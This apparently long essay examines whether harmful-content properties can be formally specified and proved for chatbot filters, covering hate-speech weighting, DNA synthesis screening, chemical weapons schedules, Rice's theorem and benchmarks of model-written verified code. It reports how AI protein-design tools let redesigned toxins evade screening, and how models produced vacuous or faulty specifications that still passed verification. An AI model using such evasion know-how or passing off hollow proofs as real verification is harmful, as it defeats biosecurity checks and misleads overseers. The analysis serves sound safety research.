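|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most islanders are thieves. | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden | 0.7 |
| Shops should refuse to serve islanders. | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted | 0.3 |
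| Islanders are ugly. | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | 0.2 |

If the developer sets a limit of 0.5, the filter blocks only the sentence about thieves. A limit of 0.05 makes the filter work like the cautious version of supervaluationism. It blocks all three sentences, because even the lowest rule weight is above the limit.

Under these probabilities, violations in different texts can be correlated. Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000 texts that only the insult rule forbids. The probability that all 1,000 are violations is 0.2, and the probability that none are is 0.8. Someone who treated the texts as independent would predict about 200 violations, which can't happen here.

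The weights could come from a survey, in which a rule gets a weight of 0.5 if half the raters follow it. But the result depends on who is surveyed, and a survey of islanders might give the insult rule a weight far above 0.2. An epistemicist could instead treat the weights as degrees of belief about where the hidden line is, but nobody could check them, because no observation reveals the line.

Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no data can determine how much each value ought to count, because data show only what people do prefer. One of the paper's examples is a content moderation system that has to balance free expression, user safety, cultural sensitivity and accuracy. Averaging over annotators resolves their conflicts "by counting heads", and asking people how to resolve those conflicts just produces more conflicting preferences.

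A weighted specification can still be useful even though, as Spizzirri rightly says, a proof can't justify the weights. Once someone has chosen them, a prover can work with a value such as 0.7 because it is an exact number. A filter that blocks whatever any of the rules forbids would need no weights, but it would still involve a value judgement, because it would always give preventing possible hatred priority over letting people speak.

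### Does harm contain too much information to specify?

Robin Young, a computer scientist at Cambridge, claims to have a mathematical proof that nobody can specify harm completely. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Let *O* be the truth about harm and *S* the specification. The entropy H(*O*) is the uncertainty about *O*, and the mutual information I(*O*; *S*) is the part of this uncertainty that knowing *S* removes. According to the theorem, if harm is external to the specification and H(*O*) is greater than zero, then

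> I(*O*; *S*) < H(*O*)

By definition, I(*O*; *S*) equals H(*O*) − H(*O* | *S*), where H(*O* | *S*) is the uncertainty about *O* that remains once one knows *S*. The inequality is therefore true exactly when H(*O* | *S*) is greater than zero, meaning the specification leaves some question about harm open. Young's proof is circular because it assumes that *O*, being external, holds information that is not in *S*, which is what it sets out to prove.

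In a later summary, *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* (2025), Young also appeals to the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't add information about its source. But the inequality also holds when no information is lost, so it can't show on its own that a gap exists.

If "external" only means that somebody outside the system defines the concept, the theorem is false. For example, an employer, not the software that checks the rule, defines who is eligible for parental leave. If half of a company's employees are eligible, the entropy of *O*, whether a randomly chosen employee is eligible, is 1 bit. If *S* is the verdict of a correctly written rule, it removes all of that uncertainty, so both sides of the inequality equal 1.

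A better version of the argument uses disagreement between annotators. Let *O* be the verdict of a randomly chosen annotator on a text, and let the specification compute *S* from the text alone. If 70% of annotators call the text hateful, knowing the text leaves about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the verdict. By the data processing inequality, knowing *S* leaves at least that much. This version doesn't assume its conclusion, and it fits Young's proposal to estimate the entropy of harm from annotator disagreement. But it shows only that no rule about the text can predict each annotator's verdict. A specification could still describe the split exactly by assigning the text a 0.7 probability of being called hateful, and a stipulated cut-off isn't meant to predict individual verdicts.

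Young also suggests measuring the quality of alignment by the ratio I(*O*; *S*)/H(*O*). A filter that passes every harmful text and blocks every acceptable one would score 1, the highest possible value, because reversing its verdicts would make them all correct. A filter that blocks everything would score 0, although it never lets a harmful text through. So even a sound proof that every specification is incomplete wouldn't show that they are all unsafe.

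*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies AI agents that pursue a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome. It proves a lower bound on how much information the specified function must carry about the true one for the agent to be safe. The proof assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning that one outcome is terrible reveals nothing about similar ones. This assumption fails for judgements about hateful text, because anyone who knows that the sentence about 90 islanders is hateful can infer the same about 91. A short rule can therefore settle many cases at once.

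### Deciding case by case

Courts apply vague standards every day without first making them precise. Hart thought the legal realists, who emphasised how freely judges decide, had exaggerated the problem. According to a summary from Pomona College, he held that most laws have clear applications, even if some cases are in the penumbra. For those cases, Hart cites the nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin, who described judges as weighing competing analogies. A new case may resemble some earlier cases where a court applied the rule and others where it didn't.

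A filter could work in a similar way, with formal rules for the clear cases and human reviewers for the others. Each ruling would leave fewer acceptable sharpenings. If reviewers decide the sentence about 40 islanders is hateful and the one about 25 is not, the range of possible cut-offs narrows from 20 to 70 down to 26 to 40. A proof could cover everything the rulings had settled so far.

Real texts don't form a neat series, however, so a ruling on one may settle little about the next. A court also hears both sides and can take months, whereas a chatbot's user expects an answer within seconds. And the filter has to recognise which cases are borderline before it can refer them to anyone, but "borderline" is itself vague.

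Even the clear cases may not be safe to automate. Schauer, in the *New York University Law Review*, recounts the legal theorist Lon Fuller's reply to Hart. Fuller imagined patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it is doubtful that a rule against vehicles in parks should forbid the memorial. Similarly, a museum caption might reproduce an old poster that calls a group vermin. The wording is clearly hateful, so a filter that sends only unclear wording to reviewers would block the caption automatically.

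## DNA sequences and chemical structures on control lists

Words such as "vehicle" and "hateful" have borderline cases, but some technical notations have almost none. Biologists write DNA as a string over four letters, and chemists can write a molecule as a string such as CCO. Either may appear in ordinary prose as a formal sublanguage, a notation with exact rules. Governments keep lists of dangerous organisms, toxins and chemicals, so a specification could forbid whatever is on those lists. Companies that make DNA to order already check orders in roughly this way.

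### Three letters at a time

A cell builds a protein by joining amino acids into a chain, and a gene is a stretch of DNA that determines their order. The cell reads the gene in groups of three letters, called codons. The four letters A, C, G and T form 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible codons. In the standard genetic code, 61 of them stand for one of 20 amino acids and the other three end the chain.

A program can therefore translate a gene by looking up each codon in a table of 64 rows. If the gene's starting point is unknown, the program has to try six translations, because reading can begin at the first, second or third letter on either of DNA's two strands. A few organisms use slightly different tables, which adds a few more translations, but all of them are easy to compute.

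Since there are more codons than amino acids, many DNA sequences encode the same chain. Take a harmless chain of four amino acids: methionine, leucine, serine and arginine. Methionine has one codon and the others have six each, so 1 × 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 sequences encode it. Here are two of them:

| | Methionine | Leucine | Serine | Arginine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sequence | ATG | CTT | TCT | CGT |
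| Another | ATG | TTA | AGC | AGA |

These sequences have the same letter at only 5 of 12 positions. A list of forbidden DNA strings that worked like a word filter would need 216 entries to cover this short chain. For a protein of 300 amino acids with three codons each, it would need about 10^143.

A checker can avoid this problem by translating each DNA sequence into amino acids and comparing the result instead. In the one-letter code for amino acids, all 216 sequences become MLSR. For this one kind of paraphrase, a finite rule does classify every version the same way.

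### How a company checks an order

A laboratory that needs a gene usually sends the sequence to a synthesis company, which ships the DNA within days. Leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common screening protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

Screening software compares each DNA order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags any match above a set threshold. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* explains that the software checks both the DNA sequence and the protein sequence translated from it. Because different codons can encode the same protein, the protein check can find a similarity that the DNA check misses.

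The simplest measure of resemblance is the share of positions with the same amino acid. MLSR and MISR agree at three positions out of four, so they are 75% identical. Real programs also allow for missing or inserted amino acids and treat some substitutions as closer than others. The result is still a number, so comparing it with a threshold always gives an answer.

Someone has to choose the threshold and build the database. Government lists mostly name organisms and toxins, and Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* points out that nobody has curated them by sequence. In 2025 the consortium spun out the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which is working with outside experts to list the sequences that screening should catch.

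Turning the name of an organism into a set of sequences takes judgement. A dangerous bacterium shares many genes with harmless relatives, such as those needed for ordinary growth, and an order for one of these genes is no cause for alarm. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, a 2024 US framework let companies exempt sequences that met its definition of a sequence of concern but posed no known risk.

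A match doesn't automatically lead to a refusal either. Gammack writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that when the software at companies like his finds a sequence of concern, the company investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before it decides whether to make the DNA. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may have a good reason to order part of a virus. The full rule therefore classifies an order together with a customer, and only its comparison of sequences is exact. A rule about medical advice similarly has to classify a text together with a patient.

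### The Paraphrase Project

Translating DNA sequences into amino acids shows when different sequences encode the same protein. But proteins with different amino acid sequences can also have the same function, and the genetic code can't be used to recognise this.

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to worry that someone could use freely available AI protein-design tools to redesign a known toxin so that it kept its function but no longer resembled anything in the screening databases. He and Bruce Wittmann, a scientist on his team, tested the idea and then brought in synthesis companies and makers of screening software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

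The project took its name from a comparison with language. A "paraphrased" protein has a different amino acid sequence but is meant to keep the original's structure and possibly its function. The researchers generated thousands of paraphrased toxins and ran them through the software that synthesis companies use.

| | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of redesigned variants | Unreliable; most variants of one toxin might have evaded screening | Greatly improved for the variants more likely to work like the original |

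The earlier finding about a single toxin comes from Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. The team worked on the problem confidentially for ten months and sent the patch to synthesis companies worldwide before publishing anything.

The researchers did all of this on computers and didn't make the redesigned toxins, which makes both columns of the table harder to interpret. A variant that passed the unpatched software may have been harmless, in which case the software was right to pass it. "More likely to work like the original" is also a computer's prediction. After the patch, the screening software agrees better with that prediction, which is probably a decent guide to toxicity but isn't a measurement of it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) notes, someone has to synthesise and test an AI-generated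 design to find out whether it does anything.

Still, the experiment shows very clearly how a syntactic check can miss a semantic property. The software applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not test for toxicity.

### What a sequence does

As Horvitz puts it, "This is about what the sequence does, not just how it looks." The sequence is the syntax, and its biological function is the meaning.

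A harmless protein can also closely resemble a dangerous one. Changing one amino acid out of more than 500 makes diphtheria toxin non-toxic, and several vaccines use the altered protein. The two versions are over 99% identical, so any check based on resemblance alone will treat them alike.

No algorithm can determine a sequence's function with certainty. This limit comes from missing knowledge rather than an undecidability theorem. A complete table of sequences and their functions exists in principle, as it does for the outputs of a chatbot with a length limit, but nobody knows what to write in most of the rows. One entry per row may not be enough either, because what a protein does depends on where it ends up and in what quantity. For example, the toxin that causes botulism is also the active ingredient of Botox.

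*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) gives a more hopeful view of partial solutions. It argues that although the number of possible proteins is vast, working proteins must satisfy physical and chemical constraints that models can learn. It proposes screening by predicted function, starting with toxins because they are the easiest to handle and later adding more complex functions, such as those that help a pathogen cause disease.

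Such a screener would rely on a learned predicate, so a theorem about it would cover only what the model classifies as toxic. Unlike with hatefulness, a laboratory could in principle test whether the model was right. But that would mean making dangerous proteins to check a filter, which most people would prefer laboratories not to do.

### From resemblance to function and back to a list

American policy ran into a version of this difficulty in 2026. Under the 2024 framework, companies were to screen every stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of a DNA strand). Tighter requirements were due on 13 October 2026. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes the change as a shift from resemblance to function, meaning that companies would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Eleven days before the deadline, the government still had not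 issued the guidance it had promised on how to apply this, so it was asking companies to enforce a semantic property without a specification.

On 5 November the White House replaced the framework. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the new rules. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, using software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also verify customers and report flagged orders. NIST will maintain the list and the algorithm for determining which sequences are of concern.

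An official algorithm would be a formal specification by stipulation. One could prove that a company's software always agrees with it, but not that the software catches the sequences that are actually dangerous. NIST is also supposed to test screeners by trying to defeat them.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and binds only those who receive federal money for life sciences research. Privately funded laboratories can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Bills in Congress would extend the requirements to the whole market, and Gammack wants such a law because companies that skip screening can take business from companies that screen. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) describes parallel initiatives in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements could spread screening further, since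 foreign suppliers want access to the American market.

*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents free, automated screening software, so cost need not be the main obstacle. The software protects customers' privacy and also works with benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. According to the paper, such screening should keep credible pandemic agents out of most people's reach for many years, though advances in protein design will probably make it less effective over time.

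### A machine that provably refuses

Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed hardware that comes with proofs about what it will do, including DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a more ambitious proof that the risk of harmful applications from any synthesised sequence stays below a conservative bound.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, objects that nobody can deduce from a sequence what harm it would cause. He argues that predicting precisely what a new virus would do to a person would require simulating the virus and the whole body, possibly over years. In 2022, perhaps the most advanced simulation of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated. The simulation would also need detailed data about the body's initial state, which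 nobody has. Even if someone produced a proof, a buyer would still have to confirm that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof.

The objection seems right to me in substance when applied to the bound on harm, though Dickson may be asking for more than is necessary, since a conservative bound doesn't require a precise prediction. Proving even a loose bound for an unfamiliar sequence requires a reliable way to infer the sequence's effect, and there currently isn't one.

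This objection is much weaker against the narrower claim. "Certain pathogens" can be a list, and whether an order resembles an entry on a list is computable. One could try to prove that a synthesiser's control software never starts a job that the matching rule flags. The theorem would not involve a simulated patient. It would also not cover dangerous orders that the rule fails to flag, a gap the Paraphrase Project demonstrates.

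Defenders of the proposal reply that the machine can permit only what is known to be safe, so it doesn't have to recognise harm. A public authority would approve sequences and attach a digital signature to each, a code that only the authority can produce but any machine can check. The synthesiser would refuse every job without a valid signature. If someone opened the case to tamper with the machine, sensors would trigger the deletion of its cryptographic keys.

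This is a conservative predicate that works for the same reason as Glukhov and colleagues' list of approved templates. A redesigned toxin has no signature, however little it resembles the original, so the machine rejects it without having to identify it. The proof would concern signatures, keys and sensors, so Dickson's worry about the human body would no longer apply, though his worry about whether the real machine matches its description would remain.

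No authority could approve more than a tiny fraction of possible DNA sequences, since there are 4^50, or about 10^30, sequences of just 50 letters. Researchers often order a new sequence to learn what it does, and nobody can know in advance that all such sequences are safe. A committee could consider them one at a time, but then people would be judging function informally, and the proof would guarantee only that the machine follows the committee's decisions. That guarantee is still worth having if the alternative is a machine that makes any sequence its owner types in.

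The new American policy includes part of this idea. According to NTI, a benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Whether a machine follows this rule depends on its hardware and software, not on biology, so engineers could try to prove that it does. The screener, however, looks for sequences of concern and doesn't require evidence that other sequences are safe.

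### Two spellings of ethanol

Chemistry has an even more exact notation. In SMILES, a widely used way of writing molecules as strings, C stands for a carbon atom and O for an oxygen atom. Adjacent letters represent atoms bonded to each other, and the reader fills in the hydrogen atoms. CCO and OCC both represent ethanol, the alcohol in drinks, written from opposite ends.

A program can recognise this by reducing both strings to a canonical form:

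1. It turns the string into a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines. Both strings give a carbon joined to a second carbon, which is joined to an oxygen.
2. It ranks the atoms by features that don't depend on the order of writing, such as the element and the number of neighbours. In ethanol this is enough to tell all three apart. In more symmetrical molecules, the program also has to compare neighbours' neighbours and break ties in a consistent way.
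3. It writes the graph out again in an order fixed by the ranks.

A given program might always return CCO as the canonical form of ethanol. Two strings denote the same structure exactly when they have the same canonical form. COC has the same three letters, but with the oxygen in the middle. It denotes dimethyl ether, a gas used in spray cans, and has a different canonical form.

So a program can decide whether two strings are "paraphrases" of each other, almost instantly for molecules of ordinary size. But in some substances a hydrogen atom keeps moving between two positions, so one substance corresponds to two graphs. Some molecules also have left-handed and right-handed forms, and a list should make clear whether it covers both. Chemists can settle such cases by convention, which makes the check exact again.

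### Families defined by structure

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, for declaration and inspection. Some entries name a single substance, while others define a family of chemicals by fixing part of the structure and letting the rest vary within limits.

Suppose an entry covers a harmless family of chemicals, the alcohols with one oxygen atom, at most ten carbon atoms, no rings and only single bonds. That one-sentence definition covers 879 structures, counting left-handed and right-handed forms as one. A program can check a string against it without listing them all. It turns the string into a graph and checks that the oxygen is bonded to just one carbon, that all the other atoms are carbon or hydrogen, and that the molecule has at most ten carbons, no rings and only single bonds. CCO passes,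 but COC fails the first test because its oxygen is bonded to two carbons.

Entries in the schedules work in much the same way. One entry in Schedule 2 covers chemicals containing a phosphorus atom bonded to one methyl, ethyl or propyl group (groups of one to three carbon atoms) but to no other carbon atoms. It excludes anything already in Schedule 1 and exempts one pesticide by name. Each of these conditions can be stated in terms of a molecule's graph of atoms and bonds, so membership is decidable. The entry also covers molecules that nobody has made yet, which a list of names or catalogue numbers would miss.

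If a chatbot's output consisted only of SMILES strings, a developer could specify that no string may denote a scheduled chemical, and a check could be both sound and complete. Of the content properties discussed so far, this one comes closest to meeting the requirements for a proof.

But the schedules are set by agreement. A chemical can belong to a listed family without being useful as a weapon, and some dangerous chemicals are on no schedule. In 2019 the treaty's members agreed to add more families of nerve agents to Schedule 1, after a 2018 attack in the English city of Salisbury. Until the change took effect, a checker that applied the schedules perfectly would have passed these agents.

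The treaty defines chemical weapons separately from its schedules. Its definition covers toxic chemicals and the substances used to make them, except where people intend them for permitted purposes and the types and quantities fit those purposes. Chlorine is on none of the schedules. Waterworks use it to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it to kill soldiers in the First World War. A graph of the chlorine molecule can't distinguish these uses. The drafters evidently knew this and made the definition depend on purpose, which an inspector can investigate but a structure matcher can't.

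### What "synthesis route" adds

"Contains no weapon synthesis route" seemed at the outset like a property that paraphrase makes hard to specify. With structures and schedules available, one can write a first version:

> *y* violates the rule if it conveys a series of steps that turns obtainable materials into a controlled chemical *c*.

It has four parts, and they are in very different condition.

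| Part | What a checker would need | How exact it is |
|---|---|---|
| *c* is a controlled chemical | Its structure and the schedules | Exact, by matching |
| The materials are obtainable | A list of what people can buy or make | Exact once someone stipulates the list |
| The steps produce *c* | A prediction of what happens under the stated conditions | An estimate, unless someone does the experiment |
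| *y* conveys the steps | An interpretation of the prose | No known general rule |

Vinegar is a convenient example, because anyone can make it. SMILES has an extension for reactions, in which the oxidation of ethanol to acetic acid looks like this:

> CCO.O=O>>CC(=O)O.O

The left side of the equation has ethanol and oxygen, and the right side has water and acetic acid, which makes vinegar sour. A program can confirm that both sides have two carbon, six hydrogen and three oxygen atoms, and it can match the product against a list. But the equation would be of little use to someone who wanted to make vinegar, since leaving a glass of vodka open to the air doesn't produce any.

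The recipe "Dilute some wine, add a little live vinegar, cover the jar with a cloth, and keep it somewhere warm for some weeks until it tastes sharp" is a usable way to make acetic acid, although it contains no formula and doesn't mention ethanol or acetic acid. If acetic acid were controlled, a structure matcher would flag the line of notation but pass the recipe.

The same thing would happen with a real control list. The treaty itself, guides for emergency doctors, histories of the First World War and export regulations all name scheduled chemicals, so they would trigger a matcher even though they need not contain a synthesis route. A matcher could also miss a text that describes a procedure but refers to the product by a nickname, or not at all. Programs can convert systematic chemical names into structures, and a dictionary can cover common names. But a phrase like "the liquid from the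 previous step" has to be interpreted in context, which brings back the problem of translating prose.

A procedure also includes conditions, such as temperatures, times, quantities and the order of steps, and any of these can determine whether it works. Chemists who run automated laboratories write procedures in formal languages, with exact commands for adding, heating and stirring. If a chatbot answered in such a language, a program could check that every step was there and identify the materials, but it couldn't prove what the procedure would produce. Chatbots mostly answer in prose, so a person or program would first have to translate their answers, and might fill in a missing temperature or correct a mistake without any indication.

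How much a recipe must spell out depends on what the reader already knows how to do. The vinegar recipe assumes that the reader can tell a healthy culture from a mouldy one. An experienced brewer hardly needs the recipe, while a beginner may fail with it several times. Published chemistry procedures also leave out a great deal because they assume a skilled reader. A chemist can judge whether a page contains a synthesis route without knowing who will read it, but only by imagining a standard reader, perhaps a competent graduate with an ordinary laboratory. If the chemist imagined a more skilled reader, sketchier pages would count as routes. The specification therefore has to include a standard reader, and the schedules don't include one.

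A developer can still check the notation exactly. A filter could extract every chemical string from an answer and test it against the schedules, and send every long run of A, C, G and T to the screening software that synthesis companies use. It would be reasonable to prove that no output contains a scheduled structure in standard notation. For the prose around the notation, the developer would have to rely on a classifier or block a wide range of laboratory procedures, whether or not they lead to anything dangerous. Anthropic chose the second option when it initially blocked almost all biology in Fable 5.

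## Program code and Rice's theorem

Code is the part of a chatbot's output whose meaning people can define most completely, because what a program produces depends on the rules of its programming language, and people wrote those rules. The result of a laboratory procedure depends on chemistry, even if the procedure specifies every step exactly.

The semantics of a programming language specifies how each instruction changes the values in the computer's memory. For example, if x is 4, `x = x + 1` changes it to 5. A sequence of two instructions makes the first change and then the second. Two programs are paraphrases of each other if they give the same output for every input, as programs that compute x + x and 2x do. "Never outputs a negative number" is a semantic property because it depends only on what the program computes, while "contains no minus sign" is a syntactic one.

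Such properties, which are hard to define for prose, are often easy to define for programs, but no algorithm can determine in every case whether a program has them.

### No program can judge all programs

Rice's theorem states that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Henry Gordon Rice proved the theorem in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

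The proof relies on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program ever stops on a given input. Suppose an algorithm H could always do this. Someone could then write a program that takes the text of any program *p*, uses H to find out whether *p* stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, this program would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H can't exist.

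Now suppose an algorithm D could decide whether a program ever prints "hello". To find out whether some program M stops on an input *w*, one could do the following:

1. Write a new program N that runs M on *w* without displaying anything, and then prints "hello".
2. If M stops on *w*, N goes on to print "hello". If M runs forever, N never prints anything.
3. Apply D to N. The answer reveals whether M stops on *w*.

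D would solve the halting problem, so D can't exist either. The same argument works for any semantic property that a program has if it prints "hello" and lacks if it runs forever without output. For other properties, we replace the last part of N with a program that has the property. If programs that run forever without output have the property, we apply the argument to the opposite property.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen used similar reasoning to show that perfect virus detection is impossible. He defined a virus as a program that can copy itself into other programs. A program could run a supposedly perfect detector on itself and spread only if the detector classified it as harmless, so either classification would be wrong.

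### What the theorem leaves possible

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that correctly answers a nontrivial question about the behavior of every program. Proofs about particular programs are still possible, and engineers have produced many.

Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A machine with one kilobyte of memory and no outside input has 2^8192 possible states, or about 10^2466. After that many steps it must have stopped or returned to an earlier state, and in the second case it will repeat itself forever. Its behaviour is therefore decidable in principle, but running it for 10^2466 steps is impossible in practice.

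Sound checks are more useful in practice. Suppose a language has only one instruction for opening a network connection. A checker can reject every program that contains this instruction, which guarantees that the programs it accepts never send data over the network. It will also reject some harmless programs, including any that contain the instruction but never execute it. Rust's compiler similarly rejects code unless it can establish that the code uses memory safely, except in sections the programmer has marked as unsafe. An operating system can also block forbidden actions when a running program attempts them, without predicting what the program will do.

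Another option is to require whoever supplies a program to prove that it obeys the recipient's safety policy. George Necula developed this approach, called proof-carrying code, in the 1990s. For example, an operating system might accept programs that filter network traffic only if they read nothing but the incoming data and a small area of working memory. It checks the proof attached to each program and refuses to run the program if the proof fails. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the checker never has to work out what an arbitrary program does. However, the system also rejects safe programs if their authors can't find a proof.

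This arrangement suits language models, which make mistakes but can try many times. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because a small checker will reject any invalid proof and the model will have to try again.

### A proof that a function finds the maximum

A specification for a function usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the input, and the postcondition states what must then be true of the output. Here is a function that finds the largest number in a list:

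```
maximum(nums):
    m = first number in nums
    for each remaining number n in nums:
        if n > m: m = n
    return m
```

The precondition is that the list is not empty. The postcondition is that *m* is in the list and no number in the list is greater than *m*.

The difficulty is the loop, which can run any number of times. To reason about it, one needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. A suitable one here is that *m* is one of the numbers examined so far and none of them is greater than *m*. The proof has three steps:

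1. Before the loop starts, the function has examined only the first number, and *m* equals it.
2. Each pass examines one more number *n*. If *n* is greater than *m*, then it is also greater than all the earlier numbers, and it becomes the new *m*. Otherwise *m* stays the same. The invariant holds in both cases.
3. When the loop ends, the function has examined the whole list, so the invariant gives the postcondition.

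Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, turns such steps into formulas and passes them to an SMT solver. If the solver succeeds, the function is correct for every non-empty list, whereas tests can cover only some lists. The proof can't establish that the user wanted the largest number instead of, say, the latest one.

No algorithm can find a suitable invariant for every correct program. In *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification*, Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues (2026) therefore have a language model propose invariants and a separate program check them. If no proposal works within a fixed number of attempts, the system reports "unknown". With the best of five models, it solved 431 of 499 problems in C. Simply enumerating candidate invariants, without a model, solved 75.

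### How well models write verified code

Verifying software by hand is slow. The seL4 operating-system kernel reportedly took more than 20 person-years to verify. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how much of this work language models can do.

*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) set 189 small programming tasks in Lean and tested code, specifications and proofs separately. OpenAI's o3 wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks and correct specifications for 52.3%, but found proofs for only 4.9%. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) gave nine models formal specifications in Dafny, Lean and Verus (a verifier for Rust). The models had to write a program and prove that it met the specification, usually with five attempts allowed.

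*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from an English description instead. The model has to write a specification, prove it equivalent to a hidden human-written one, and then write a program and prove it correct. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeats this test with newer models that could use Lean's tools and had more time. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) moves from single functions to 43 whole code repositories, with 2,705 specifications in total.

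| Test | What the model must write | Best single system |
|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Proof, in one attempt | 11.2% (a specialised prover) |
| Vericoding, Dafny | Program and proof | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Vericoding, Verus | Program and proof | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Vericoding, Lean | Program and proof | 17.9% (GPT-5) |
| CLEVER, 2025 | Specification, program and both proofs | 1 of 161 tasks |
| CLEVER, repeated in 2026 | Specification, program and both proofs | 59 of 161 tasks (Claude Opus 4.6) |
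| Vero | All programs and proofs for a repository | 27 of 43 repositories (GPT-5.5) |

If a task counts as solved when any of the nine models solved it, the vericoding rates rise to 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. Those models date from 2025, and the two attempts at CLEVER suggest that such figures quickly become outdated. On Vero, GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but left 16 repositories unfinished. Many of the remaining proofs depended on facts about the whole repository that GPT-5.5 hadn't found.

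Some short requests also involve difficult mathematics. One CLEVER task asks for the *n*th Fibonacci number that is prime. Nobody knows whether there are infinitely many such primes, so nobody can prove that a program searching for the *n*th one always stops.

### Specifications that people or models got wrong

As proofs get easier to produce, it matters more whether the specification matches the request. For the benchmark by Thakur and colleagues, annotators spent an average of 25 minutes on each specification, and reviewers spent another 15. Sosso and colleagues still found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 specifications, and the benchmark's creators accepted every finding. In another 13 tasks, the English description had a second defensible reading, and a model could fail by choosing it.

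Of the 80 faulty specifications, 48 contained mistakes in the Lean code. The most common was writing "P and Q" instead of "if P, then Q". For the maximum function, this would require that the list is not empty *and* that *m* is its largest number. No program can satisfy that for an empty list. Most of the other errors came from misreading the English.

A program can be proved correct against a faulty specification. The agent with Claude Opus 4.6 produced such proofs for 34 of the 81 tasks whose specification or supporting definitions were wrong. Lean accepted the proofs because they validly showed that the programs met the specification as written. The same problem can occur when Amazon's service translates a policy into rules.

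Specifications written by models have similar problems. Bursuc and colleagues manually inspected a sample of their successful results and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. *Vero* avoids some errors by letting agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification. This exposed several mistakes that human reviewers had missed, but it can't detect a satisfiable specification that describes the wrong behavior.

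The most extreme result comes from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), which used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that writes Dafny code as an intermediate step. On a set of simple tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny checked properties such as termination but proved nothing about their results. Only 1.9% had a postcondition that referred to a separate specification. A postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference, so the share of useful proofs may be higher, but it can't exceed 5.3%.

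A postcondition can also be nearly worthless. In one of Vempaty and colleagues' examples, the specification for a maximum function requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Their system requires every program to refer to a specification, but 11% to 15% of its verified programs still failed hidden tests.

Giving the model the code along with the request can lead to a worse specification if the code is wrong. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines this with 1,403 C programs. Models sometimes wrote weak specifications or copied the program's mistake into the specification, and the faulty program then passed verification. More advanced prompts didn't fully solve this.

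For code, however, people can often test a specification on examples. The VERINA tasks include wrong outputs that a good specification must reject. If a function should remove the third number from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, the specification must accept 1, 2, 4, 5 and reject 1, 2, 4. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements to measure how well they match. The labels come from running code, from proofs or from existing benchmarks. Nobody can label examples of "harmful" this way, because no program computes the right answer.

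### When the old program is the specification

Translating code from one programming language to another does not require an English description. Much of the world's basic software is written in C, which lets programs read or overwrite the wrong part of memory, a common source of security holes. TRACTOR, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, aims to translate large amounts of C into Rust automatically. *ORBIT* (2026) describes a public set of 150 C programs that TRACTOR's participants use to test their tools.

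For a translation from C to Rust, the specification can be that the two programs give the same output for every input. This specification is exact, and the same one works for every program. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can check it for all pairs of programs, but a translator can supply a proof for each pair.

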